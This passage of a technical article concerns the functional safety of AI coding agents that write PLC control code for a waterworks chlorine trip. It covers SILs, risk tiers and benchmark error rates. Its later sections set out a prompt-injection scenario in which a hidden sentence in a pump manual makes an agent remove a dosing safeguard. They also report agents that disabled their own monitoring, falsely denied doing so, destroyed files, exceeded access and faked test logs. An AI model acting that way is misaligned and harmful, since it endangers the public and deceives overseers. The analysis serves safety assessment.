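*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the technical report, excludes language models and considers examples such as an adaptive control system on a modified NASA F-15. That system was meant to let a pilot fly with normal control movements after some of the aircraft's control surfaces had stopped working.

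### How the next edition of IEC 61508 treats the classes

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the idea under the name "software technology class". According to IEC, the draft of Part 1 completed its enquiry stage in May 2025. The draft applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with extra requirements from the planned ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft clause does not mention class III, so the standard apparently does not cover it.

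Two notes in IEC's draft limit what a supplier could claim. The first allows SILs for hardware that runs software of any class. A plant could therefore run a class III model on a computer designed for SIL 3, but the SIL would cover the hardware, not the model's decisions. Under the second, people can apply the draft to part of a safety function, such as a tool, but it provides no final SIL for that part, so a supplier could not use it to certify "a SIL 2 agent".

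It is less clear whether a coding agent needs a technology class. Under IEC's draft scope, Part 3 covers software that developers use to build a safety system as well as software that runs in one. The sentence on technology classes names classes II and III but omits the words that would show whether Part 3 applies to them. If the classes do not apply to tools, a class III agent could write code for the SIL 2 trip without a required tool level, provided the plant detects errors directly in the agent's output. If they do, the standard might exclude the same agent.

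All of this is draft wording. Voting on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC had not published the new edition by early December. An earlier schedule had set publication for 7 September 2026. IEC's summary of the final text confirms that the scope includes a clarification on AI and software technology classes, and refers readers to external guidance. The summary does not repeat the draft's rule for class II, so a plant should not write that rule into a contract as adopted text.

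The specification that would supply the requirements for class II is also unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* began as a single document, and ISO/IEC registered three separate parts in May 2024. BSI says a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing them.

| Part of TS 22440 | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | Registered in May 2024; a committee draft has since appeared |
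| 2 | Guidance | Registered in May 2024 |
| 3 | Examples | Committee draft; comments closed in April 2026 |

The catalogue entries give no publication date for any of the three parts. For now, a plant that puts its agent in class II has to find and justify the extra methods itself.

### Does AI need a SIL?

The technology classes do not set a target for how dependable an AI system must be. Braband and Schäbe argue that engineers can determine the SIL of a system that performs a safety task in the usual way. In a hazard analysis, they treat the control system as a black box and work out what would happen if it acted wrongly. A nursing robot that gives medicine would therefore need a SIL, while an assistance system normally would not if a person could always override it. By this reasoning, the chlorine trip needs SIL 2 whether it uses relays or a neural network.

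Braband and Schäbe's more unusual proposal is that AI could meet the level by having part of the SIL's failure budget, which normally covers only hardware, assigned to machine learning errors. They regard machine learning as a form of statistics, similar to fitting a line to data, so they expect some errors even after careful development.

Suppose an AI model in the chlorine trip learns from past data to recognise overdoses, and makes one decision during each overdose. The readings during overdoses follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 6 milligrams per litre and a standard deviation of 0.7. If the model recognises an overdose only above 4 milligrams per litre, the probability that it misses one is

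Φ((4 − 6) ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.0021

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability of a value below a given point. The whole trip may have a PFD of at most 0.005. With a hardware test every six months, the hardware contributes 0.0025, which brings the total to 0.0046, just under the limit. But if the training data are slightly wrong and the true mean is 5.8 instead of 6, the model misses about 0.0051 of overdoses, and the total rises to 0.0076, well over the limit.

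This sensitivity helps explain why Braband and Schäbe require a correct statistical model, representative training data, a way to detect outliers, and a justified measure of how well the model fits. They call their own worked example academic because it assumes the true distributions are known to be normal. Evidence from operation could in principle replace some of the analysis, but they say SIL 1 would require 3 million hours without failure, or about 340 years for a single unit.

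Applying this budget to a coding agent would be harder. An AI model in the trip that misjudges one reading may judge the next correctly, but a fault in a program the agent wrote would be systematic. The plant's operators would need to know how likely a block is to contain a dangerous fault after all its checks. If one block in 1,000 had a fault that always disabled the trip, this would add about 0.001 to the PFD, and more frequent hardware tests would not reduce that contribution unless they exposed the fault.

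Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that the usual SIL approach can hardly be adopted for machine learning because its rules for selecting safety measures at each level do not account for software based on machine learning. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, also sees major limitations in transferring established software safety techniques to AI. These objections are compatible with Braband and Schäbe's view that the safety function needs a SIL, and the disagreement is about how anyone could show that the AI meets it.

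Adler and Klaes propose an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe enough for its use. They discussed the idea in a workshop with experts from industry, German accident insurers and standards bodies. For a coding agent, such a case could include details that a single grade would omit, such as whether the engineer who wrote the tests had already seen the agent's code. However, two plants could write very different arguments, and an assessor would have to judge each one separately.

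*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, objects that AI models are typically built for 80 to 99 percent accuracy, which is too low to meet the failure rates SILs require. At SIL 4, a function may fail only about once in 100,000 years. The comparison is a useful warning, but accuracy and failure rate measure different things. A model that makes one decision an hour with 99 percent accuracy would make about 88 mistakes a year. How many of those are dangerous depends on the type of mistake and on whether other equipment catches it.

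*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) points out that other equipment can make a whole system more reliable than its parts. Car designers, for example, can meet ASIL D, the highest automotive safety integrity level, with two ASIL B components if these are properly independent. Two agents that use the same language model would not be independent in this sense.

Diemert, Millet and colleagues (2023) discussed levels for AI in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper at the workshops of SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that estimates which SIL a system using AI could achieve. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) still describes SIL equivalents for the most advanced AI as a direction for research, despite long-standing reservations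 about SILs.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that the levels AI developers already set for their own models could be a counterpart to integrity levels. These levels link a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs, so they do not show how reliably the model writes ladder logic. IEC's draft for the third edition keeps the SIL for the safety function instead of creating a separate one for AI, and uses the technology class to decide which requirements apply to the software.

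### Risk tiers for agents

Some newer schemes grade an agent according to how an organisation uses it. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

- **Freedom to act:** autonomy, scope of decisions, authority to take actions, and control over other agents.
- **Spread of harm:** number of systems within reach, number of people a mistake could affect, reversibility, and the chance that one action sets off others.
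- **Data:** memory, sensitivity, the risk from combining information, and the routes by which information can leave.

A score of 3 on any dimension, or full autonomy, puts an agent in Tier 3, the high-risk tier. Tier 1 requires a score of 1 on every dimension, and the remaining agents go into Tier 2. The framework also calculates an average score, which Liu and colleagues say helps to separate Tiers 1 and 2. But under their published rules the average cannot change the result, because an agent with only ones averages exactly 1 and any agent with a 2 is already in Tier 2 or higher.

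At the waterworks, an agent that edits the dosing program would be in Tier 3 because its mistakes could affect the public. An agent that only explains the program could also be in Tier 3 if the plant classifies its controller projects as highly sensitive data, so the tier would not show whether an agent can change the program.

Liu and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that low scores on other dimensions should not offset a single high risk. That is sensible for an initial screening, but it differs from LOPA, which gives credit for each independent protection. ARC does not calculate how much the alarm and the chlorine trip reduce the risk, so a plant could not use ARC's tiers to decide whether those protections are sufficient.

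ARC has an extension for coding assistants. It lists 20 capabilities, such as writing tests and reviewing code, and 20 risk factors, including prompt injection, skipped code reviews and access to production systems. It also describes four ways of deploying an assistant:

| Deployment | Expected tier |
|---|---|
| Suggests code but cannot change files | 1 |
| Changes files, with approval | 2 |
| Works through many steps for 30 minutes or more, and may skip approvals | 2 or 3 |
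| Has access to production, cloud or regulated systems | 3 |

The capabilities and deployment types help users choose their scores but are not part of the calculation. This can produce inconsistent results. In Liu and colleagues' worked example, a tool that only suggests code falls in Tier 2 instead of the expected Tier 1 because it remembers the session and may see confidential code.

The tiers mainly determine which governance steps apply. Tier 1 calls for measures such as documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 adds limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 adds outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may require approval from the company's board. Some of these are technical controls, but the tiers do not specify how reliable the controls must be or which tests the agent's code must pass. For example,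 a kill switch could stop an agent mid-edit, but it would not remove a faulty dosing block that an engineer had loaded into the PLC a month earlier.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently and that the result describes the agent only at the time of assessment. They recommend a new assessment whenever the agent's capabilities, tools or deployment change. They say the framework currently works best for financial services and healthcare, so a waterworks would have to adapt it. It could still help a plant inventory its agents and decide which need attention first.

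*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) calls for a scheme with stricter engineering content, a shared assurance framework modelled on the graded certification used for aircraft and cars. The paper surveys agents in four fields, including power systems and communication networks, and reports similar gaps in each, such as a lack of standard tests for trustworthiness and limited use of formal verification together with monitoring during operation. The framework is still a proposal. To set grades for coding agents in control systems, its designers would need to know how often those agents make dangerous mistakes and how many of those mistakes a plant's checks catch.

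## How often do agents get control code wrong, and could testing prove a SIL?

In published tests, language models still write a good deal of faulty control code. The best models tested do well on short, simple programs but much worse when several jobs share equipment. Engineers can turn a valve's failure rate into a probability of failure on demand (PFD), but turning these error rates into an integrity level would take a kind of evidence that the benchmarks do not provide.

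### Code that compiles but does the wrong thing

Researchers first tried to make generated PLC code more reliable by checking the language model's output. LLM4PLC (2024) sends the language model errors from a compiler and a model checker, a program that searches for situations in which the code would break a stated rule. AutoPLC looks up worked examples and repairs code using a vendor's compiler, and Agents4PLC divides planning, coding and checking among several agents. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) describes an early experiment in which such checks raised the success rate from 47 to 72 percent.

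Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, tested eight language models alone and with adapted versions of these three systems. The 301 tasks used Structured Text, the standard text language for PLCs (Siemens' SCL is a version of it). Chen and colleagues ran each generated program alongside a reference program and compared the outputs after every scan. About 84 percent of the programs compiled, but only 72 percent behaved correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone solved 84.39 percent of the tasks. Across all the models working alone, 87 percent of programs were correct when the reference program had at most 20 lines, but only 49 percent were correct when it had more than 80.

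Testers also miss more faulty programs when they check the outputs less often. Chen and colleagues found that, of 157 programs that behaved wrongly, checking only the final outputs missed 98 and checking every fifth scan missed 34. In one program, a chain of four bits was wrong for two scans until a reset hid the error. A two-scan error in the chlorine trip might not move a slow valve, but it could clear an alarm before the operator saw it.

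### Testing against a simulated plant

Checking that a program's outputs match the expected ones does not show what happens to the equipment. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected generated programs to simulated factory machines. After each scan, the simulator moves the machines according to the program's outputs and calculates the sensor readings for the next scan. Suppose a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises a lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper closes slowly, the lift goes up without the workpiece.

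The benchmark has 100 tasks, half in motion control and half in material handling. Each task runs under several conditions, such as different starting positions or response times, for 473 cases in all. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks several functions of one job, and hard tasks independent jobs that share equipment or space. GPT-5.5 completed 83.96 percent of the easy cases, 84.09 percent of the medium cases and only 24.51 percent of the hard ones. The table shows its results for each type of task.

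| Difficulty | Motion control: completed | Motion control: broke a safety rule | Material handling: completed | Material handling: broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.33% | 1.67% | 97.83% | 0% |
| Medium | 75.58% | 7.05% | 93.06% | 1.77% |
| Hard | 15.97% | 65.12% | 27.87% | 32.24% |

The chlorine trip on its own would probably count as an easy task. A dosing system that serves two treatment lines, each with its own requests and interlocks, would be closer to the hard tasks.

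Kim and colleagues also measured how often programs failed after passing a basic check of their form and their inputs and outputs. For GPT-5.5, 520 of 1,393 such cases, or 37.33 percent, ended in an incomplete task, a broken safety rule or both. The program broke a safety rule in 231 of these failures, including 16 in which it still completed its task. Failure rates for the other five models ranged from 30.68 to 87.67 percent. Acceptance by a commercial PLC compiler did not help much, since 179 of the 452 cases with accepted AutoPLC programs still failed.

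Four systems that generate and then verify code gave no consistent improvement over the model alone. Using GPT-5.5, LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and the newer SemaPLC completed between 52.85 and 63.00 percent of all cases, while GPT-5.5 alone completed 61.10 percent in a matched run. The programs that Agents4PLC formally verified did better. They covered 11 tasks and completed 37 of 40 cases without breaking a safety rule. But the verifier ran out of time on 69 other tasks, and the 11 were probably simpler.

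These figures probably understate what current agents can do. In the direct tests, each model had to write the whole program in one answer, with no compiler, simulator or chance to correct it, whereas a product such as Siemens' agent works in a loop with tools. AI companies have also released newer models since. The four verification systems did have tools, but Kim and colleagues had to adapt the systems and limit their budgets. The results are also hard to transfer to a waterworks, because the tasks come from manufacturing and nobody has compared the simulated machines with measurements from real equipment. The hard tasks are also much larger than the easy ones (an average of 128 signals in motion control, compared with about 9), so size may explain part of the drop.

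### A gate that cancels old test results

If an agent edits a program after testing it, the passing test report no longer covers the code the plant receives. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a completion gate designed to prevent this. The agent reviews its code against the requirement, compiles it within the whole project, and runs a copy with forced inputs. The gate counts a pass only if the log of the agent's tool calls supports it, and any edit cancels every earlier pass. After a failed check, the agent can make at most two repairs. If the program still does not pass, the system reports the task as incomplete.

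In one refinery task, the program had to choose a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed, with the transmitter fault taking priority. The agent's program compiled but used 2,500 in both situations. A run with low flow exposed the error. After the agent corrected it, the gate required all the checks to be run again.

Tu and colleagues, who include engineers from the robot maker KUKA, tested the system with seven language models on two sets of tasks:

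- **117 separate functions.** SemaPLC had an average verified-pass rate of 72.6 percent, compared with 63.9 percent for the best earlier system. A program passes if a formal verifier confirms at least 80 percent of its required properties, so a trip could pass even if the unconfirmed property is that the valve closes.
- **65 parts of existing projects.** SemaPLC had an average dynamic score of 52.2 out of 100, compared with 31.4 for the best earlier system. The score is the share of output signals that match a hidden reference program while both run, and a program that does not compile gets zero.

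With GPT-5.5, a stronger model, SemaPLC's advantage was smaller. It scored 65.4 on the project tasks, and Agents4PLC scored 63.6. In a closer look at one model, 17.3 percent of all checks gave a wrong value while an input was beyond its limit, compared with 7.1 percent in normal operation. The number of scenarios of each kind may explain part of the difference, but the errors beyond the limit matter for safety because a safety function has to work when a reading passes its limit.

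The tests themselves were often faulty. The 117 functions came from the Agents4PLC benchmark. PLC engineers audited it for Tu and colleagues and found defects in the pass criteria of 43 tasks, including wrong constants, contradictions and properties that are true of any program. They eventually revised 53 tasks. In a separate set of SemaPLC programs, the verifier could not decide any of the 174 properties for programs with a timer. The chlorine trip uses a timer to close the valve after 10 seconds above the limit.

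KUKA has built SemaPLC into its engineering software, and Tu and colleagues report that it cut PLC development time by an average of 45 percent. The figure comes from internal project reports rather than a controlled comparison, and it does not measure how many faults reached the customer.

Other researchers have since tested how reliable the gate's approval is. Chen and colleagues ran SemaPLC's released software with GPT-4o, an older model, on their 301 tasks. The gate accepted 75 programs, of which 69 were correct, and rejected 42 correct programs. In Kim and colleagues' tests, programs for 89 of the 100 tasks passed SemaPLC's own checks, but those programs completed only 242 of 414 cases and broke a safety rule in 81. One likely reason is that SemaPLC's runtime tests force the inputs, so programs are never tested against machines that respond late or not at all.

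### One misreading in both the code and its tests

Agents4PLC failed one of the easy PLCWorld tasks even though its program had passed formal verification. The program has to make a gripper release a workpiece to a receiver that is ready for it. According to the task description, an input called X22 turns on once the receiver has the workpiece. The agent took X22 to mean that the receiver was ready, so its program waited for X22 before opening the gripper. But X22 could not turn on until the gripper had opened. Kim and colleagues ran the program under three conditions, and each time the workpiece stayed in the gripper for all 1,600 scans.

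The agent had also written the properties for the verifier to check. One made the opening command depend on X22, and another required X22 to be on whenever the program opened the gripper before finishing the task. The verifier correctly confirmed that the program met these properties. But the verifier had no model of the gripper or the receiver and allowed X22 to be on or off at any time, so it could not detect that X22 would never turn on.

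The mistake broke no safety rule, because a gripper that stayed shut did no harm in this task. A similar mistake in a chlorine trip would be dangerous. Suppose a switch turns on when the shut-off valve has closed, but the agent takes the signal to mean that the valve is ready to close. During an overdose, the program would wait for the signal before closing the valve, so the valve would stay open. The agent's tests would still pass, because they would check that the program never closes the valve without that signal.

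Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several protections that should be independent. If one block in 10 is faulty and independent tests miss one fault in 10, then one block in 100 is faulty and passes. But if the same misreading causes the faults and shapes the tests, the tests miss nearly every such fault, and close to one block in 10 is faulty and still passes.

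*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect in ordinary Python programs. The researchers collected faulty programs written by five language models and asked the same models to write tests. Tests from the session that contained the faulty code detected about 14 percent of the faults, compared with about 25 percent for tests from a fresh session in which the model saw only the task description. The number of tests and the amount of code they covered did not explain the difference, and asking the model to reason step by step did not remove it. Both percentages are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find.

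Chen and colleagues built this separation into a system called CycleGen. The model first writes tests in a separate session, and the system then uses them to choose among five candidate programs. Together with compiler repairs, this raised the average success rate from 74.63 to 83.31 percent, though GPT-5.5 improved only from 84.39 to 86.71 percent. Chen and colleagues warn that the tests are still not independent, because the same model writes both the tests and the programs from the same requirement.

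A stronger check compares the agent's work with something the agent did not write. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had an agent build simulations of production lines, and 93 of its 108 attempts were valid. The other 15 ran normally but gave wrong answers, and only a comparison with reference models revealed all of them. In a separate industrial case, the agent's models exposed a similar error in a published model built by experts. The waterworks could get this kind of check from a simulation of the dosing line, built by someone who knows the valve and its switches and has not seen the agent's code.

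### How many clean trials would be enough?

Suppose the waterworks wants to show by testing that at most one in 1,000 of the agent's changes is dangerous. If the true probability of a dangerous change is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For small p, that gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 100 clean trials, the plant can therefore claim only that fewer than about 3 percent of changes are dangerous. The table applies the rule to three claims.

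| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The trip's program fails in at most 2.5×10⁻³ of overdoses | 1,200 simulated overdoses | 20 hours, at one a minute |
| At most 10⁻³ of the agent's changes are dangerous | 3,000 changes, each correctly judged | 11.5 years, at five changes a week |
| A function in constant use fails dangerously at most 10⁻⁶ times an hour | 3 million hours of operation | 342 years for one unit |

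The figure of 2.5×10⁻³ assumes that the trip as a whole is allowed to fail in 5×10⁻³ of overdoses and that its hardware, tested every six months, accounts for half of that. Statistical testing is therefore feasible for a SIL 2 trip program. The agent is much harder to test, because each trial is a new piece of work that someone has to judge. If an engineer needed an hour to judge each of the 3,000 changes, that alone would take almost two years of full-time work.

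One dangerous change among the trials would raise the number needed from about 3,000 to about 4,700. A failure in a finished program would set testing back further, because the plant would have to correct the fault, and the corrected program is a different program whose trials would have to start from zero.

Whoever or whatever judges the trials also has to be more reliable than the claim. If an engineer wrongly approves one dangerous change in 10, 3,000 approvals can support a rate of dangerous changes no lower than about 1.1×10⁻³. A benchmark with defective pass criteria for 43 of 117 tasks could not support a claim of one in 1,000.

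### Trials that resemble real use

The arithmetic is valid only if the trials resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that testers must draw tests at random from the operational profile, which describes how often each situation occurs in practice. The test equipment must also reproduce the real environment. For the chlorine trip, the profile consists of overdoses, which may start quickly or slowly, at high or low flow, and sometimes with a drifting analyser. If the tester runs the same overdose 1,200 times, the later runs add almost no evidence.

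Records of normal operation are weak evidence of how control code behaves in rare conditions. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) asked a language model to reconstruct 47 PLC programs from recordings of their inputs and outputs. The model's programs reproduced the recording exactly in 43 cases, but only 12 still matched the originals exactly on inputs chosen to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault. One pulse generator matched on every scan of the recording but on only 13 percent of scans with the new inputs. When Chang and Khan also gave the model one recording of rare behaviour, average agreement on new inputs of that kind rose from 80 to 98 percent. A year of normal operation at the waterworks would similarly show little about whether the trip works, because normal operation does not activate it.

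Trials also have to be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. In PLCWorld, GPT-5.5 went through 1,419 cases in three rounds, but each program ran under several conditions and each task came up three times, so the cases were not independent. If they had been, its overall success rate of 62.65 percent would have had a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way. Kim and colleagues accounted for the grouping by task and got an interval of 55.43 to 69.88 percent, which is almost three times as wide. The 1,419 cases therefore contain about as much information as 170 independent ones.

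Changing an agent's model weakens the evidence from earlier trials, because those trials tested programs written by the previous model. In PLCWorld, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 61 percent of cases overall, compared with 53 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flash did worse than Pro on the hard tasks, with 4.86 percent against 11.81 percent in motion control and 17.21 percent against 22.13 percent in material handling. Flash and Pro are different product lines, not successive versions of one product, but a supplier could make a similar switch.

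The old trials are still some evidence about the new model, since a supplier's next model is often better. But even a small doubt matters when the target is strict. Suppose the plant's engineers are 90 percent sure that the new model is at least as safe as the old one, and think that otherwise one in 100 of its changes might be dangerous. That doubt alone adds 0.1 × 0.01, or 10⁻³, to the estimated probability that a change is dangerous, which is as much as the target allows in total. The plant can repeat all its trials with the new model if a simulation can judge the results automatically, but if engineers have to judge them, the supplier may replace the model again before they finish.

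### The case against relying on tests alone

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone can never justify very high confidence. If a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a one in two chance of running for another n hours without failure. Aircraft makers need a catastrophic failure rate no higher than about 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would take around 115,000 years of testing to demonstrate. They instead examine how a system works and how its developers built it, until they have good reason to believe that it contains few or no faults.

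That prior confidence lets assessors conclude more from each test. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, assessors who are 95 percent sure that a system has no faults, and then see n hours without a failure, can expect about 10n more failure-free hours. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the most pessimistic conclusion for a range of starting beliefs, so that assessors do not have to defend a single one. The method is hard to apply to a language model because its inner workings are opaque, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible for AI at present.

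One reply is that an industrial plant rarely needs a rate of 10⁻⁹. Bloomfield and Rushby associate SIL 1 to SIL 3 with weak and modest levels of assurance, roughly 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. They accept that valid statistical testing could be enough for some AI systems with modest requirements, but say the usual AI benchmarks don't qualify. They consider even a claim of 10⁻³ demanding, because every assumption about the test conditions has to hold.

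The other reply is to verify the program and leave the agent out of the argument, as a plant does when it checks code with a theorem prover. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this if engineers have built and assured the verification tools by traditional methods. This reply is stronger for PLC code because an engineer can inspect a 20-line trip block and conclude that it is probably free of faults, which nobody can do for a language model. The plant can combine that inspection with 1,200 simulated overdoses, and both stay valid when the supplier changes the language model.

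Verifying the output has limits too. A verifier that cannot handle timers cannot show whether the chlorine trip acts in time, and the misread gripper signal passed verification because the properties being checked were wrong. Verification also covers only the programs it is applied to, and a waterworks might verify its trip but accept hundreds of small changes to screens, alarms and drive settings after a quick look.

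### Why an error rate is not a PFD

A benchmark error rate measures how often a model writes a bad program across a set of tasks, while a PFD applies to one installed safety function, so GPT-5.5's failure rate of about 16 percent on easy PLCWorld cases is not a PFD of 0.16. Most of GPT-5.5's failures in the benchmark broke no safety rule, nobody had reviewed the programs, and the mix of tasks does not match the work of any particular plant. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Tu and colleagues gave their tasks to human engineers, so the results do not show whether an agent makes more mistakes than the person it would replace. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) reports several sets of tests on industrial agents and avoids confusing error rates with PFDs by not pooling the counts into a safety probability.

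Software faults also persist, which an average PFD doesn't show. Suppose 100 waterworks each install a trip block written by an agent, and one of the blocks never closes the valve. The average PFD from this fault is 0.01, but 99 plants don't have the fault, and the trip at the remaining plant will fail at every overdose.

To use an error rate in the safety calculation, the waterworks would have to convert it into a frequency:

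extra overdoses a year = agent's changes a year × share with a dangerous fault after all checks × overdoses each fault causes before someone removes it

With 50 changes a year to the dosing program, a faulty share of 10⁻³ and two overdoses per fault, there would be 0.1 overdoses a year. The calculation for the chlorine trip already assumed 0.1 dosing loop failures a year from all causes, so the total would double to 0.2. The trip would then need a PFD of at most 2.5×10⁻³ instead of 5×10⁻³. Of these inputs, a benchmark helps to estimate only the share of faulty changes before the plant's own checks.

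## What happens to a security level when an agent can be misled or exceed its task?

An agent's error rate on test programs doesn't measure two other ways the agent could cause an overdose. Someone outside the plant may mislead it, or it may do more than the engineer asked. IEC 62443 handles both poorly because many of its requirements separate people and programs that have permission from those that don't. A coding agent has permission and works under a valid account, but it acts on text that strangers may have written, such as a pump manual, a service ticket or a comment in a contractor's project file.

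### One sentence in a pump manual

An AI coding agent reads the comments in a program, which a compiler discards. Its language model receives the engineer's request, the program and any manuals as one stream of text, with no fixed rule for identifying which parts are instructions. Prompt injection exploits this. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of 5 December, describes how attackers can hide prompts in emails, invoices and customer tickets to trick an organisation's AI tools into unauthorised actions. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's official term for AI.) The FBI's examples come from office work, but a waterworks also receives documents from outside, and these could contain hidden prompts too.

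Suppose an attacker hides a sentence in a manual for the dosing pump. It could affect the water in four steps:

1. A contractor emails the manual to the waterworks, and an engineer copies it to the engineering workstation. The malware scanner finds nothing, because the file contains only text.
2. The engineer asks the agent to set the drive's parameters from the manual. The agent sets them, but it also follows the hidden sentence and removes the flow correction from the dosing block.
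3. The engineer checks the parameters, overlooks the other edit and loads the program into the controller through the usual conduit.
4. At night, the flow drops by half and the dose doubles to 4 milligrams per litre. The trip closes the valve only above 4.0, so it may not act.

The attacker misled the agent without breaking into a zone, logging in or using malware, and relied on the agent's programming skill. Running the language model on the plant's own computers would remove the conduit to the supplier's cloud, but the model would still read the same manual and could be misled by it.

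### Requirements that hold while the dose doubles

The waterworks could meet its target under all seven foundational requirements throughout this attack.

| Foundational requirement | Why it does not stop the edit | How it can still help |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | The agent logs in correctly | It shows which account made the edit |
| Use control | The agent may edit the dosing program | It can keep the agent from editing the trip or loading programs |
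| System integrity | The edit is authorised, so the system sends no alert | It can detect changes to the program after approval |
| Data confidentiality | The attack does not depend on stealing data | It limits what an attacker can learn about the plant beforehand |
| Restricted data flow | The manual and the new program travel by permitted routes | It can keep the path to the SIS closed |
| Timely response to events | The log shows ordinary engineering work | Investigators can find the other edits from that session |
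| Resource availability | The pump keeps running | It offers little help here |

Restricted data flow and use control help most, because they limit what the agent can reach, whatever its reason for acting. Raising the other targets would achieve much less. Even the second approver that SL 4 requires would have to compare the old and new programs, rather than read the agent's summary, to notice the missing flow correction.

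An achieved level of SL 3 can therefore accurately describe the engineering zone and still give no assurance about the dosing block. The level measures how well the zone resists people who lack permission, but IEC 62443 has no scale for how well the agent resists persuasion.

### Agents that exceed their task

Agents can also weaken a safeguard when nobody is attacking. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October. In the first, a user had told an agent not to send messages while it searched the history of a chat system. During a later repair, the agent treated that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. In the second, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's connection to a monitor to make it match a reference version. The agent then falsely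 told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

In both cases, the agent considered whether to preserve the safeguard and took a routine instruction as permission to weaken it. OpenAI suggests that this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too far, but says it has no satisfying explanation. Neither incident involved industrial equipment, but the second has a close parallel in a control project. If an engineer asked an agent to make the dosing program match a supplier's template that had no high-chlorine alarm, the agent might delete the program's alarm.

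In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected many more incidents from ordinary software work. They started with 16,586 problem reports from the pages of 13 AI models and coding tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Three language models filtered these down to 789 candidates. People then read the candidates and removed set-up errors, feature requests and bugs with no operational effect. This left 547 confirmed failures, none of which depended on a malicious request.

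| What the agent did | Incidents | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed code, data or files without permission | 134 | 24.5% |
| Went beyond its access limits | 100 | 18.3% |
| Reported an action or investigation without evidence of having done it | 86 | 15.7% |
| Produced false evidence, such as an invented test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| Presented unsafe or unverified work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |

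One incident can appear in several rows. In one case, a developer told an agent to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent reported that it had restored the file, but the changes were still there. Al Hasan and Biswas call such false reports "deception", but they are describing the observable output and make no claim about intent.

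An outdated document can mislead an agent as effectively as a malicious one. In another incident, an agent relied on project notes that were eight days out of date, wrongly concluded that the login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild it. Industrial plants often keep drawings that no longer match the equipment. If the waterworks had replaced its analyser but not updated the drawing, an agent might mistakenly change the program to suit the old analyser.

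Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the failures, nearly 60 percent, as high (severe damage that people could repair with extensive manual work) or critical (immediate and irreversible harm). Bug fixing and configuration together accounted for more than 65 percent of all incidents, and about two-thirds of the failures in each were high or critical. Both tasks are central to what vendors now sell for PLC projects. The most common contributing factor, in 244 incidents, was that the agent gave an explicit instruction too little weight compared with its main task.

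These percentages are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many sessions went well and people are more likely to report a deleted project than a clumsy comment. Bug fixing may lead the list partly because developers often use agents for it. The reports also come largely from 2025, concentrate on a few popular tools such as Claude Code, and concern general software. A waterworks can't use the percentages in the calculation for its chlorine trip, but it can use the types of failure as prompts in a hazard study. For each task the agent performs, the team could ask what would happen if the agent ignored a limit, deleted something or wrongly reported success.

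That last type of failure is especially important because plants often rely on reports. If an agent falsely writes "alarm tested, no faults" in the change record, an engineer may skip the test. The integrity requirement would not trigger an alert for the approved change, the valid account or the false statement.

### The same account, a different model

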